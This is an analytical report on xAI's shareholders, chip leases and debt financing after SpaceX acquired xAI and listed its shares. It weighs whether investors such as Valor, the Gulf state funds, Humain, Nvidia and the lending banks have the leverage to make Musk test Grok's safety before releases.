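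SpaceX's listing has somewhat weakened Musk's hold on Valor. Anyone can now buy SpaceX shares, so Valor has little access left to sell. Once any restrictions on early investors end, Valor can also sell its own shares without asking Musk, and with $68 billion in tradable stock it could risk a dispute with him. But Neuralink and The Boring Company are still private, and Gracias joined both boards the month before the listing.

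Days before the listing, Musk wrote on X that Gracias's stake came from two decades of investing and from "absolute support", even when SpaceX looked likely to fail. That support mattered a lot to Musk because Gracias kept backing SpaceX while some of Valor's clients objected. The post suggests that Gracias would lose much of his standing with Musk if he openly opposed him.

The evidence better supports the view that Gracias depends on Musk than the view that he has independent influence over him. Gracias could probably persuade Musk to make a cheap change, such as hiring an outside firm to test a model, if Musk had no strong view about it, but he would be much less likely to stop a release that Musk wanted. He has 0.8 percent of the votes and a board seat that Musk can take away, so his only leverage is the threat to leave. Because he is one of Musk's closest friends, resigning publicly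 over safety would get a great deal of attention, but he could do it only once.

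## Gulf and Saudi investors

Investors from the Gulf states are freer to disagree with Musk than Gracias is. The biggest are state funds with hundreds of billions of dollars in other assets, and Musk has no say over who runs them. Besides money, they offered xAI other support, chiefly a site for a large data centre in Saudi Arabia.

| Investor | Owner | How it came in | Disclosed spending on xAI shares | SpaceX shares after the mergers |
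|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom Holding | Prince Alwaleed bin Talal (controlling) | Twitter, then Series B and C | $800 million | 42.4 million |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Twitter, then Series C and E | None | Undisclosed |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | Series C | None | Undisclosed |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Series C and E | None | Undisclosed |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Aramco | Series E | $3 billion | About 28 million (estimate) |

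### Kingdom Holding

Kingdom Holding's position is the best documented because the company is listed on the Saudi stock exchange and reports its large investments there. The company came to xAI through Twitter, in which it and the prince together invested $130 million in 2011, according to MEED, a business magazine covering the Middle East. They kept their shares when Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Argaam's *KHC acquires stake in xAI for SAR 1.5B* (2024) reported that Kingdom Holding then invested $400 million in xAI's Series B round and another $400 million in its Series C.

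After its second purchase, Kingdom Holding described itself as the second largest investor in X and xAI (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI*). Valor had invested more than Kingdom Holding in xAI alone by the following April, so Kingdom Holding was probably also counting the prince's shares in X.

The two mergers left Kingdom Holding with 42.4 million Class A shares, or 0.34 percent of SpaceX, according to a company filing made after the listing and cited in Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026). Most of these shares came from xAI rather than from Twitter. At the Series B and C prices, $800 million bought about 52 million xAI shares, which became 37 million SpaceX shares after the later split. The prince also owns shares in his own name. In February 2026 Kingdom Holding valued its investments and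 his at $9.2 billion combined, about twice the value of its stake alone.

Kingdom Holding gained a lot from Musk's deals. It expected the SpaceX acquisition alone to add 11.6 billion riyals ($3.1 billion) to its net assets (Argaam, *KHC says xAI revaluation increases NAV by SAR 11.6B*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by June the SpaceX stake was worth roughly half of Kingdom Holding's market value. The listing terms also barred it from selling the stake for up to 180 days, until 9 December 2026 at the latest. If it started a public quarrel that lowered SpaceX's share price, it would hurt its own shareholders.

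### The state funds of Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi

The Qatar Investment Authority, through a subsidiary, committed $375 million to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 and bought into xAI's Series C two years later. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) reported in September that the authority had joined a $10 billion raise valuing xAI at $200 billion. The raise was probably part of Series E, since SpaceX's accounts show no series between D and E, and xAI had sold most of Series E by the end of 2025.

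Oman's state news agency announced on 18 December 2024 that the Oman Investment Authority had bought a stake in xAI but gave no amount, according to *Oman buys stake in Elon Musk’s AI company* (Sertin, 2024). The fund already owned SpaceX shares, and its own statement on the xAI purchase reported an annual return of more than 37 percent on them. SpaceX's 2026 acquisition of xAI therefore increased the fund's SpaceX holding.

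MGX, a technology fund backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UAE Preferred, and Qatar's fund also owns part of Anthropic. A fund with stakes in competing AI companies would have trouble getting a board seat at any of them, because its director would learn things that company's competitors want to know. But the fund is well placed to compare the companies' published safety practices, and it could ask xAI why it does less than a rival.

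None of the three funds has disclosed how many SpaceX shares it received. Even a fund that had bought a quarter of Series E, for $5 billion, would have received less than 0.4 percent of SpaceX.

### Humain's $3 billion

Humain builds data centres and develops AI models in Arabic. Saudi Arabia's main state investment fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched it in May 2025. On 1 November 2026 the state oil company Aramco took 49 percent, leaving PIF with 51 percent, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026).

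Humain's $3 billion purchase is well supported. The company announced it in a press release and confirmed that its xAI shares had since become SpaceX shares. xAI's Series E announcement in January didn't name Humain, probably because Humain bought late. Fortune (2026) dates the investment to February, shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX's accounts show that xAI sold enough preferred stock early in 2026 to cover both Humain's purchase and Tesla's.

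At the Series E price, Humain's investment would have converted into about 28.5 million Class A shares, worth $3.8 billion when SpaceX listed. That would have been about 0.23 percent of SpaceX before the listing, close to Bloomberg's estimate of 0.24 percent, as reported by the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. Humain had owned a little over 1 percent of xAI and called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in the company.

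PIF also owns 16.87 percent of Kingdom Holding, which holds SpaceX shares, and it ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares in the listing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). If PIF got the full $5 billion and also controlled every share held by Humain and Kingdom Holding, it would have about 0.8 percent of SpaceX and less than 0.2 percent of the votes. It may have bought more since. By November, SpaceX made up 80 percent of PIF's US stock investments (Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026)). But PIF would have to buy vastly more shares to affect a vote against Musk, who has 85 percent of the votes.

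### Data centres, chips and ties with Washington

Hussein Al-Attas, a financial adviser, argued in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kingdom Holding-PIF Partnership Soars to $6.83 Billion on SpaceX Stake* that Saudi capital had changed from a passive source of funding to an active strategic partner. The shareholdings don't support his claim, but Humain's business with xAI might.

In November 2025, at a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, Musk announced that xAI and Humain would develop a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Nvidia's chips (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025)). That is about half of what SpaceX's whole AI segment had installed by March 2026. The framework agreement also covered a national network of computing sites and the use of Grok across the country, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre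 with HUMAIN*. Humain planned to build Grok into HUMAIN ONE, its software for government bodies and businesses.

A year later, the data centre still seems to be only a plan. Musk said its first phase would be 50 megawatts (Argaam, *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia*, 2025). The companies did not say where it would be (Oladimeji, *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center*, 2025).

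Humain has started building elsewhere. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes the first 100 megawatts of a campus on the Red Sea coast. The cloud company Nebius may take up to half of that, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The same report lists several of Humain's projects and customers but doesn't mention xAI. In November Humain also signed a loan of up to $293 million for chips, which covers only about 25 megawatts.

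In October 2026 Humain agreed with Nvidia on another 84 megawatts of AI computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed US customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). That customer could be xAI, since 50 megawatts matches the first phase Musk described, but many other American companies might want that much.

When Humain and xAI made their agreement, US companies also needed a Commerce Department licence to send the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf. The New York Times reported that uncertainty over Saudi access to those chips had delayed the xAI deal, according to Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*. Humain wants to supply 6 percent of the world's AI computing by 2034 and can't come close to that without American chips. Having an American partner that would use some of the chips probably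 made Washington more willing to approve their export.

The investments were also partly diplomatic. The forum coincided with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018, and Fortune (2025) reported that Humain announced a deal with Nvidia and Amazon for 150,000 chips during the same trip. Qatar had promised to invest $500 billion in the United States, and its investment in xAI helped it keep that promise. A Gulf fund that fought with Musk over how he tests Grok would put some of these benefits at risk, because they depend on good relations with the US government and American technology companies.

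### What US rules allow a foreign state to own

A chip export licence can specify who may use the chips, how the operator must guard the site and what it must report. These conditions apply to the data centre and would not change shareholders' rights. They could still limit what Humain can do with a data centre that houses xAI's equipment, even if Humain owned the building.

Other export rules restrict what a foreign shareholder may learn. Under US arms-export law, showing a foreign national technical data about rockets can count as an export, which generally needs government approval. SpaceX makes rockets and spy satellites, so a foreign investor's representative would have to stay out of many conversations there.

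Foreign-investment review matters more for shareholder rights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury leads, examines foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review small stakes in companies that make sensitive technology or hold sensitive personal data on large numbers of people, if the investor gets any of the following:

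- a board seat, a board observer or the right to nominate one
- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a part in certain major decisions, other than by voting its shares.

SpaceX clearly makes sensitive technology, and X probably holds enough personal data to qualify too. A fund that buys ordinary shares without these rights generally stays outside the review. If it asks for them, CFIUS can approve the deal, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it.

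Gulf funds therefore have a reason to stay passive. An investor pressing xAI on safety would want a board observer and perhaps unpublished model test results. Having a board observer would expose a foreign fund to CFIUS review, and access to the test results might too. An American fund could ask for both without this risk. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it is unclear whether it examined any Gulf investments in xAI.

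Politics has favoured Gulf investors over Chinese ones. Senators Warren and Kim wrote to the Department of Defense about Chinese investment in SpaceX, noting the military's heavy reliance on the company. ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, reported that SpaceX barred investors from China and Hong Kong from buying shares in its listing. Meanwhile, PIF and Kuwait's state fund were placing orders worth billions. ProPublica also obtained a list of SpaceX's earlier private investors, which included an entity linked to Qatar's royal family.

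### Influence over X and its users' data

Critics of the Gulf governments use X, and some post anonymously because they could go to prison for what they write. A state that owns part of X might ask it to remove posts or reveal who is behind an account. It might also want Grok's answers about its rulers to be less critical. In October 2022, US senator Chris Murphy asked CFIUS to investigate the Saudi stake in Twitter over similar concerns.

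The shares give these states very little formal power to do any of that. Kingdom Holding has about 0.07 percent of SpaceX's votes, no Gulf investor is known to have a board seat, and Musk has far more votes than he needs to refuse their requests. A fund that negotiated access to user data as part of its investment would risk a US review.

However, a government can put pressure on X without owning any of it. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he took payments in exchange for information about users. The case involved an employee's access to Twitter's systems, which CFIUS rules on shareholders would not have prevented. Governments can also threaten to block X within their borders.

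The planned data centre in Saudi Arabia could pose a greater risk than the shares. If xAI processed Grok conversations there, Saudi authorities could demand them under Saudi law, and a company with billions of dollars of equipment in the country would find it harder to refuse. The size of the risk depends on whose data xAI would keep there, which the companies have not explained.

### What they might press for

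Judging by their plans, the funds would first ask for more computing capacity in their own countries, a bigger share of the chips, and better Arabic. Slower releases would not help with any of these. But a government that uses Grok in its offices has practical reasons to care whether it works properly, and could insist on testing each new version before installing it. It would demand this through its contract as a customer, and would not need to own shares. In Saudi Arabia, the tests might concentrate on religion, politics and sexual content, and leave out dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

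Humain announced its investment in xAI after SpaceX had bought the company. By the time of that acquisition, some countries had blocked Grok because it produced sexualised deepfake images of women, Fortune (2026) reported. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, called xAI a "high-impact platform", and the announcement did not mention the deepfakes. Companies seldom criticise a business in the press release about investing in it, so the omission is weak evidence about what Humain may have told xAI in private.

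Humain would have more leverage over xAI once xAI depended on a Saudi site. If 500 megawatts of xAI's computing ran there, Saudi Arabia would control the power supply and permits, and xAI could not quickly move the work elsewhere. Until then, Humain's main leverage is the prospect of building the site, but Humain wants it built too.

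## Nvidia, leased chips and borrowed money

The Saudi data centre is still only a plan, so xAI has had to find its computing power elsewhere, and selling shares paid for only part of it. xAI borrowed $5 billion in June 2025, and from that autumn it rented Nvidia chips from a fund that Valor had set up to buy them. It also owed about $12.5 billion from Musk's purchase of Twitter, and the interest on that debt was more than $1 billion a year.

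Lenders put their conditions in contracts, which Musk can't override with his voting control. If any funder made xAI promise to test its models before releasing them, a loan agreement would be a good place to look for that promise.

### Borrowing at 12.5 percent

Morgan Stanley arranged the June 2025 debt in three parts, all due in June 2030. The last two columns show what xAI had to pay if it repaid early, as a percentage of the amount it still owed.

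| Part | Amount | Yearly interest | Repaid before mid-2027 | Repaid in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured notes | $3 billion | 12.5% | 106.25% | 103.13% |
| Fixed-rate loan | $1 billion | 12.5% | 103% | 101% |
| Floating-rate loan | $1 billion | 7.25 points above a benchmark rate | 103% | 101% |

Interest on the two fixed-rate parts came to $500 million a year, or 16 percent of the AI segment's 2025 revenue. The floating-rate loan added a little over $110 million, based on benchmark rates at the time.

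The notes were *secured*, meaning xAI pledged assets to the lenders. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders could seize and sell those assets before ordinary creditors got anything. Several xAI subsidiaries also guaranteed the debt, so the lenders could pursue them too. One of these was CTC Property, which has one of xAI's data centre campuses.

The early-repayment charges protected lenders against a different risk. Somebody who lends at 12.5 percent for five years loses a good investment if the borrower finds cheaper money after one. This happened in March 2026, when SpaceX repaid the notes with a penalty of $518 million, or 17 percent of the amount owed. The penalty on the two loans was $221 million, or 11 percent. Both penalties were far above the percentages in the table, probably because the contracts also made an early borrower pay much of the interest due up to mid-2027, a common term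 known as a *make-whole* clause. Repaying $5 billion of debt after about eight months therefore cost $739 million in penalties, more than a full year's interest.

Investor demand for the debt was modest, even by the standards of risky corporate debt, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. The lenders therefore had more bargaining power than the Series E buyers, who competed to invest, and they used it to get high interest, pledged assets and guarantees. There is no sign that they asked for anything related to how xAI tested Grok.

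### How xAI rents its chips

xAI wanted to own most of its data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied heavily on cloud companies, but it couldn't fully pay for Colossus 2, its second large site in Memphis. It turned to Valor to raise the money, according to Investing.com's *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), which was relaying a report in The Information. The arrangement works like this:

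1. Valor sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure, and raises part of the money from investors.
2. Lenders supply the rest and take the chips as security.
3. The fund buys the chips from Nvidia.
4. An xAI subsidiary rents them, typically for five years. It has a *triple net lease*, under which the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep.
5. The fund uses the rent to repay its lenders with interest, and its investors share what is left.

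xAI and Valor signed three of these leases, in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. Total payments under them are $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million, or about $20.2 billion altogether.

The investment firm Apollo has said that its funds led $3.5 billion of financing for one of the deals, a $5.4 billion purchase of chips and other equipment, according to tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. This is almost certainly the second lease, for which SpaceX recorded a debt of $5,365 million. xAI will pay nearly $1.3 billion more than that in rent, and the difference covers the lenders' interest and the investors' profit.

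SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments on each lease, so the fund can demand its rent even after the chips have lost most of their value. Verdict and The Deep Dive both reported that the chips would serve as collateral in place of xAI's other assets, which made the leases sound safer for xAI than they were. Without the guarantees, xAI could stop paying, hand back the chips and lose nothing else.

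SpaceX also accounts for the first two leases as loans. xAI in effect sold the chips to Valor's fund and rented them back for so much of their useful life that accountants did not count the deal as a sale. The chips therefore stay on SpaceX's books as its own property, and what it owes Valor's fund counts as debt, which stood at $9.0 billion at the end of March 2026.

This $20 billion is separate from the $20 billion of Series E, although the two are easily confused. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (October 2025) described a single financing that included both equity and debt in a vehicle that would buy the chips. When the round closed in January, Storyboard18 still gave the planned split as about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt. Nearly all of Series E turned out to be equity, and the leases were additional. Adding the two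 sums would still overstate what investors and lenders put in, because the $20.2 billion in leases is five years of rent and includes their profit.

Valor's chip lease with xAI probably gives Gracias little extra influence over Musk. If xAI missed its payments, the fund could presumably take back chips that xAI needs to train and run Grok. But it couldn't do so merely because xAI had released a model too early, unless the lease allowed it, and no known term does. Valor also needs the rent to repay its own lenders. Shutting down the chips would hurt the fund's investors as well as xAI, and Gracias would be acting against a company whose board he sits on.

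### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia has two kinds of stake in xAI. It bought shares in Series C and Series E, and it invested in Valor's fund. Apollo described Nvidia in its announcement as an anchor limited partner in the fund. A *limited partner* puts money into a fund but leaves the manager, here Valor, to run it. An anchor investor commits a large sum early, which helps attract others.

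Bloomberg reported that Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion. The October 2025 plan combined the share sale with the vehicle, so that figure could cover either stake or both. If all of it went into Series E, Nvidia ended up with the same small holding in SpaceX as Tesla did.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly signs another blockbuster AI supply deal* criticized the October plan on the grounds that Nvidia would be paying for its own sales. If Nvidia puts $2 billion into a fund that then spends $20 billion on Nvidia chips, it gets its $2 billion back as revenue, and its sales look stronger than if customers had to find all the money themselves. If xAI later ran into trouble, Nvidia could lose both the investment and the customer. The fund's lenders might then sell thousands of used chips in competition with Nvidia's new ones.

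Nvidia has replied that it invests in customers to speed up the adoption of AI, The Deep Dive reported. On this view, the money helps a real buyer get equipment sooner. The financing partly supports this view. Even at $2 billion, Nvidia would have supplied only a tenth of the planned total, and Apollo and the other backers had no chips to sell and good reason to ask whether xAI could pay the rent. xAI also used the chips. The criticism is fairer as a warning about what happens if many of Nvidia's customers depend on such help at once.

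Nvidia's influence over xAI comes mostly from its chips. xAI built Colossus 2 around them and couldn't quickly replace them with another company's. Nvidia could, in theory, refuse to deliver the next batch until xAI published its safety tests. But it would lose billions of dollars in sales, and its other customers would wonder what it might demand of them. Nvidia is not known to have attached any such condition to its chips or its money.

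### The debt from the Twitter purchase

Twitter itself borrowed part of the price when Musk bought it in 2022. Banks led by Morgan Stanley had promised the loans and expected to sell them quickly to other investors, but they couldn't find buyers at an acceptable price and kept the debt for more than two years. They sold it in early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026).

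When xAI took over X that March, X's loans came with it, so xAI's investors now owned part of a company that was paying for Musk's purchase of a social network. By the end of 2025, X owed $6.5 billion on one loan, at 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, and $6.0 billion on another, at a fixed 9.5 percent. X had pledged almost everything it owned as security.

The next table shows all the debt in SpaceX's accounts before and after it replaced these loans. The table leaves out about $1.2 billion of other equipment leases.

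| Debt, $ million | End of 2025 | End of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the Twitter purchase | 12,470 | 0 |
| xAI's June 2025 notes and loans | 4,990 | 0 |
| Chip leases and other equipment finance | 4,562 | 9,105 |
| Older Twitter notes | 27 | 27 |
| SpaceX's bridge loan | 0 | 20,000 |
| **Total** | **22,049** | **29,132** |

The Twitter loans made up 57 percent of the total at the end of 2025. Of the debt in that column, only a small part of the equipment finance was ordinary corporate borrowing by SpaceX before it bought xAI.

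### How buying xAI put SpaceX in default

SpaceX bought xAI as a separate subsidiary, a structure meant to leave SpaceX with no obligation to repay these debts, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm’s length*, citing Reuters. Lenders could still pursue xAI itself.

SpaceX, however, had its own agreement with a group of banks. In February 2025 they had agreed to lend it up to $1.5 billion whenever it asked, through a revolving credit facility. SpaceX hadn't borrowed any of the money, but the agreement still limited how much its subsidiaries could owe. Banks often ask for this limit because a subsidiary's assets go first to the subsidiary's own lenders, and the parent's lenders get only what is left.

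On 2 February 2026 xAI and X became SpaceX subsidiaries and brought roughly $17.5 billion of loans with them. SpaceX was in default the same day. The structure that protected it from xAI's lenders did nothing to help, because the banks had restricted exactly this kind of debt. SpaceX's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver* (2026) lists three breaches:

- The group had pledged assets to other lenders beyond what the facility allowed.
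- It had more debt than the facility allowed.
- Subsidiaries with large debts had not guaranteed SpaceX's borrowing from the banks, as they had to.

SpaceX called this a *technical default*, which usually means that a borrower has broken a promise but hasn't missed a payment. Under a typical facility, lenders can then refuse to lend more and demand repayment. SpaceX had drawn nothing, so there was nothing to repay. But a company about to sell shares to the public would not want to explain an unresolved default to investors.

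The banks forgave all three breaches on 2 March, four weeks after the acquisition. In return SpaceX gave up any legal claims it might have had against them over the facility and agreed to pay their costs. The waiver took effect only once a new $20 billion loan to pay off xAI's and X's debts was in place or about to be. The banks also stated that this was a one-time waiver and did not oblige them to forgive any other breaches.

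They loosened the terms at the same time. The facility limits SpaceX's debt, minus part of its cash, in proportion to its earnings. SpaceX could apparently subtract half of its cash before the change and 85 percent after it, so for each $10 billion in the bank it could owe another $3.5 billion without breaking the limit.

This is the clearest known case in which a funder could hold a Musk company to a promise after Musk had done a deal he wanted. His majority of the votes in SpaceX could not cure the default, so he needed the banks to agree. SpaceX had a good reason to pay off the $17.5 billion of debt anyway, since it could borrow at less than half the rate, so the repayment doesn't show that the banks forced it. Several of the same banks were also making the new loan and would earn fees from it, so they had little interest in a dispute.

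### Replacing the old loans

The new loan was a *bridge loan*, meant to last only until the borrower finds permanent financing. Goldman Sachs led the lenders, who also included Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, according to Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan*. The loan ran for 18 months, and SpaceX could extend it twice, by three months each time.

SpaceX used $18.9 billion to repay the five old debts, including interest it already owed and $1.16 billion in penalties, of which $425 million was for X's loans. Refinancing lowered its interest rate to about 4.6 percent. At that rate, $20 billion costs roughly $0.9 billion a year, compared with the $1.8 billion that Outlook Business reports for the old loans. The saving would have covered the penalties in about 16 months.

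SpaceX's debt rose to $29.1 billion by the end of March because the second chip lease added more than $5 billion and the refinancing loan was larger than the loans it replaced. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) reported that the refinancing helped cut total debt from $22.05 billion to $20.07 billion, but that figure seems to leave out the chip leases.

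The bridge loan lasted less than four months. On 23 June, eleven days after SpaceX's shares began trading, SpaceX (2026) announced that it was selling $25 billion of bonds and would use the money to repay the loan in full. The bonds fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay between 5.35 and 6.65 percent interest, a total of about $1.46 billion a year. This is more than the bridge loan cost, but SpaceX won't have to repay any of the bonds for five years. The bonds are unsecured, so buyers have no claim on particular assets.

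Orders for the bonds peaked at $89 billion, according to Outlook Business, although SpaceX's shares had just lost about a quarter of their value in three trading days. Buyers did ask for a fairly high return, with the ten-year bonds set to pay about 1.4 percentage points more than US government debt, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026).

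SpaceX did not urgently need the money. It told bond buyers it had $100.8 billion in cash and similar assets on 19 June, as Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reported. By 30 September it had $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents, not counting marketable securities, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

The AI business is also much better able to cover its costs. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than nine times the first-quarter figure. Much of the growth came from renting computing power to other companies, and some came from SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Interest on the bonds is about $370 million a quarter. Lenders could dictate terms in June 2025 because xAI had few other choices, but SpaceX is no longer in that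 position.

### What the lenders' contracts cover

The *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026) has 21 headings for SpaceX's promises to its lenders. Besides the limits on debt and pledged assets and the ban on moving Starlink outside the group, they include promises to:

- supply accounts and certificates, notify the lenders of certain events, keep proper records and allow inspections
- limit moves into different kinds of business
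- obey the law in general, with separate promises on sanctions and corruption.

None of the headings mentions AI models, testing or releases, and neither does any known covenant in xAI's or X's debts. The closest is the promise to obey the law. If a law required xAI to test its models or publish the results, ignoring it might also breach the loan. But lenders usually limit this promise to violations serious enough to threaten the borrower's finances, so a missing safety report that drew a modest fine probably wouldn't count. The right to inspect wouldn't help much either, because banks use it to check the books and the property, and few have anyone who could judge whether a language model is dangerous.

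Lenders ask about harm to outsiders when it could cost them money. SpaceX had to make formal statements to the banks about lawsuits and its compliance with environmental law. A bank that lends against a factory wants to know whether the soil is contaminated, because the clean-up bill could leave the owner unable to repay. A bank could treat an unsafe AI model as the same kind of risk and ask for an outside test before each major release. xAI's lenders would have some reason to ask, because by March 2026 the company faced several lawsuits over sexualised images made with Grok.

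So far the expected cost of lawsuits seems too small for lenders to concern themselves with how xAI tests Grok. At the end of 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for losses in all its lawsuits, less than half of what it paid in penalties to get out of its old loans. Ross Pamphilon, a fund manager at Impax Asset Management quoted by Outlook Business on SpaceX's credit, named Starlink's growth and whether the AI business could support itself before it ran out of equity. A legal claim large enough to threaten repayment would give lenders a direct interest in how Grok is tested, but they would probably notice it only after the harm had happened.

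The limits that the banks did set have also lost most of their force. Repaying the bridge loan ended its covenants, and bonds from financially strong companies normally carry few covenants. The $1.5 billion credit facility runs until 2030 on terms the banks matched to the bridge loan's, but SpaceX could give it up with little effect on its finances. Even the limit on debt barely restricts a company with this much cash. In June, 85 percent of SpaceX's cash came to about $86 billion, more than the new bonds and all the chip lease payments combined.

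Robert Schiffman, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects SpaceX to need more debt to pay for its expansion, and each new loan would give lenders another chance to set terms. SpaceX could replace a single bank that insisted on safety tests as easily as a single investor. The five banks behind the bridge loan would have had a better chance of securing such tests by acting together in March 2026, when SpaceX needed both a waiver and $20 billion.

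## The 2025 merger of xAI and X

The banks had some leverage over Musk in March 2026 because he needed their consent. A year earlier, he could merge xAI with X without anyone else's consent because he held most of the votes in both companies. He announced the deal and its price in a post on X on Friday 28 March 2025. The merger made the investors who had bought Twitter part-owners of an AI company and gave xAI outright ownership of a network that was already distributing Grok.

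### Who owned X

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022. Banks lent $13 billion, Musk put in at least $24 billion, and 19 partners supplied about $7.1 billion. The partners ended up with a little under a quarter of the company, according to Fortune (2023).

Musk (2022) told the SEC in *Amendment No. 6 to Schedule 13D* how much each partner had promised. The last column below shows which partners xAI later named as buyers of its Series B or C shares.

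| Partner | Promised for Twitter, $ million | Named in xAI's Series B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding | 1,894 | Yes |
| Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle | 1,000 | No |
| Sequoia Capital | 800 | Yes |
| Vy Capital | 700 | Yes |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | 500 | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 400 | Yes |
| Qatar's state fund | 375 | Yes |
| Aliya Capital Partners | 360 | No |
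| Fidelity | 316 | Yes |
| Brookfield | 250 | No |
| Nine others | 544 | No |
| **Total** | **7,139** | |

The prince contributed Twitter shares that he and Kingdom Holding already owned, valued at the purchase price of $54.20 each. This made them the largest shareholder after Musk, according to Fortune (2022). The partners marked "yes", who also owned part of xAI by the time of the merger, had promised $4.5 billion, or 63 percent of the partners' total.

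X tried to keep its full list of owners secret, but in August 2024 a federal judge ordered the list's release at the request of the journalist Jacob Silverman. The list had nearly 100 names, including Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey and the rapper Sean Combs, according to *Tech journalist, represented by RCFP attorneys, forces disclosure of X Corp.’s investors*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

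### How X's shares fell and recovered

Fidelity's funds publish estimates of what their holdings are worth, which gave outsiders a rare look at X's value. One fund valued its stake at $19.66 million at the end of October 2022, days after Musk's purchase of the company, and at $8.63 million a month later, according to Reuters' *After Musk’s buyout Twitter faces turmoil as Fidelity funds slashes value* (2022). Diaz (2024) reported in *Fidelity cuts value of X stake, implying 73% decline in former Twitter* that by February 2024 the same stake was worth $5.28 million, 73 percent below its October 2022 value.

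Fidelity's estimate of the value of its X shares was lowest in the summer of 2024, at almost 79 percent below what it had paid. Because Fidelity owned shares, its loss is better applied to the $31 billion or so that shareholders had put in than to the whole $44 billion price, which included money that banks had lent. All of X's shares together were then worth less than $7 billion. Sherwood News used the whole price when it calculated that X was worth $9.4 billion that September.

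Then, in October 2024 alone, Fidelity raised its estimate of X's value by 32 percent and its estimate of xAI's by about 70 percent. The two increases were probably connected because X owned part of xAI, according to *Fidelity boosts valuations of its stakes in Elon Musk’s X and xAI* (Ma, 2024). A 32 percent rise on just under $7 billion is about $2.1 billion. X's 250 million xAI shares were worth $3.0 billion at the Series B price, so a 70 percent rise in their value also comes to $2.1 billion. Fidelity apparently thought that X's stake in xAI had gained value and that the social network itself had not recovered at all. Without that stake, X's shares would have been worth roughly $4 billion.

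In March 2025, just before the merger, news came out that X had sold nearly $1 billion of new shares at a valuation of about $32 billion. Musk was one of the buyers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s X raises almost US$1 billion in new equity funding* (2025). Darsana Capital Partners also bought shares. It had bought some of X's debt earlier that year, so it had a second reason to want X to look healthy.

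X's debt explains part of this jump. If a business is worth $20 billion and owes $12 billion, its shares are worth $8 billion. If the business doubles in value to $40 billion and the debt stays the same, the shares are worth $28 billion, three and a half times as much. X's business had also improved. Advertisers were coming back as Musk gained influence in the Trump administration, and the banks had finally sold their loans. Still, in *Investors Are Overvaluing Musk's X*, Peers thought the new price was too high for a company whose revenue was nearly half what it had been in 2021.

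### How the exchange worked

SpaceX sets out the mechanics in the accounts it published before its listing:

1. A new company, X.AI Holdings Corp., became the parent of both businesses.
2. Each common share in X Holdings became 2.776 common shares in the new parent.
3. Each share in the old xAI became one share in the new parent, and preferred shares stayed in the same series.
4. The xAI shares that X itself owned were left out of the exchange.

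Common shareholders of both companies received the same class of share they had held, so no one gained or lost high-vote stock in the swap. The same 2.776 ratio applied to X employees' outstanding stock awards.

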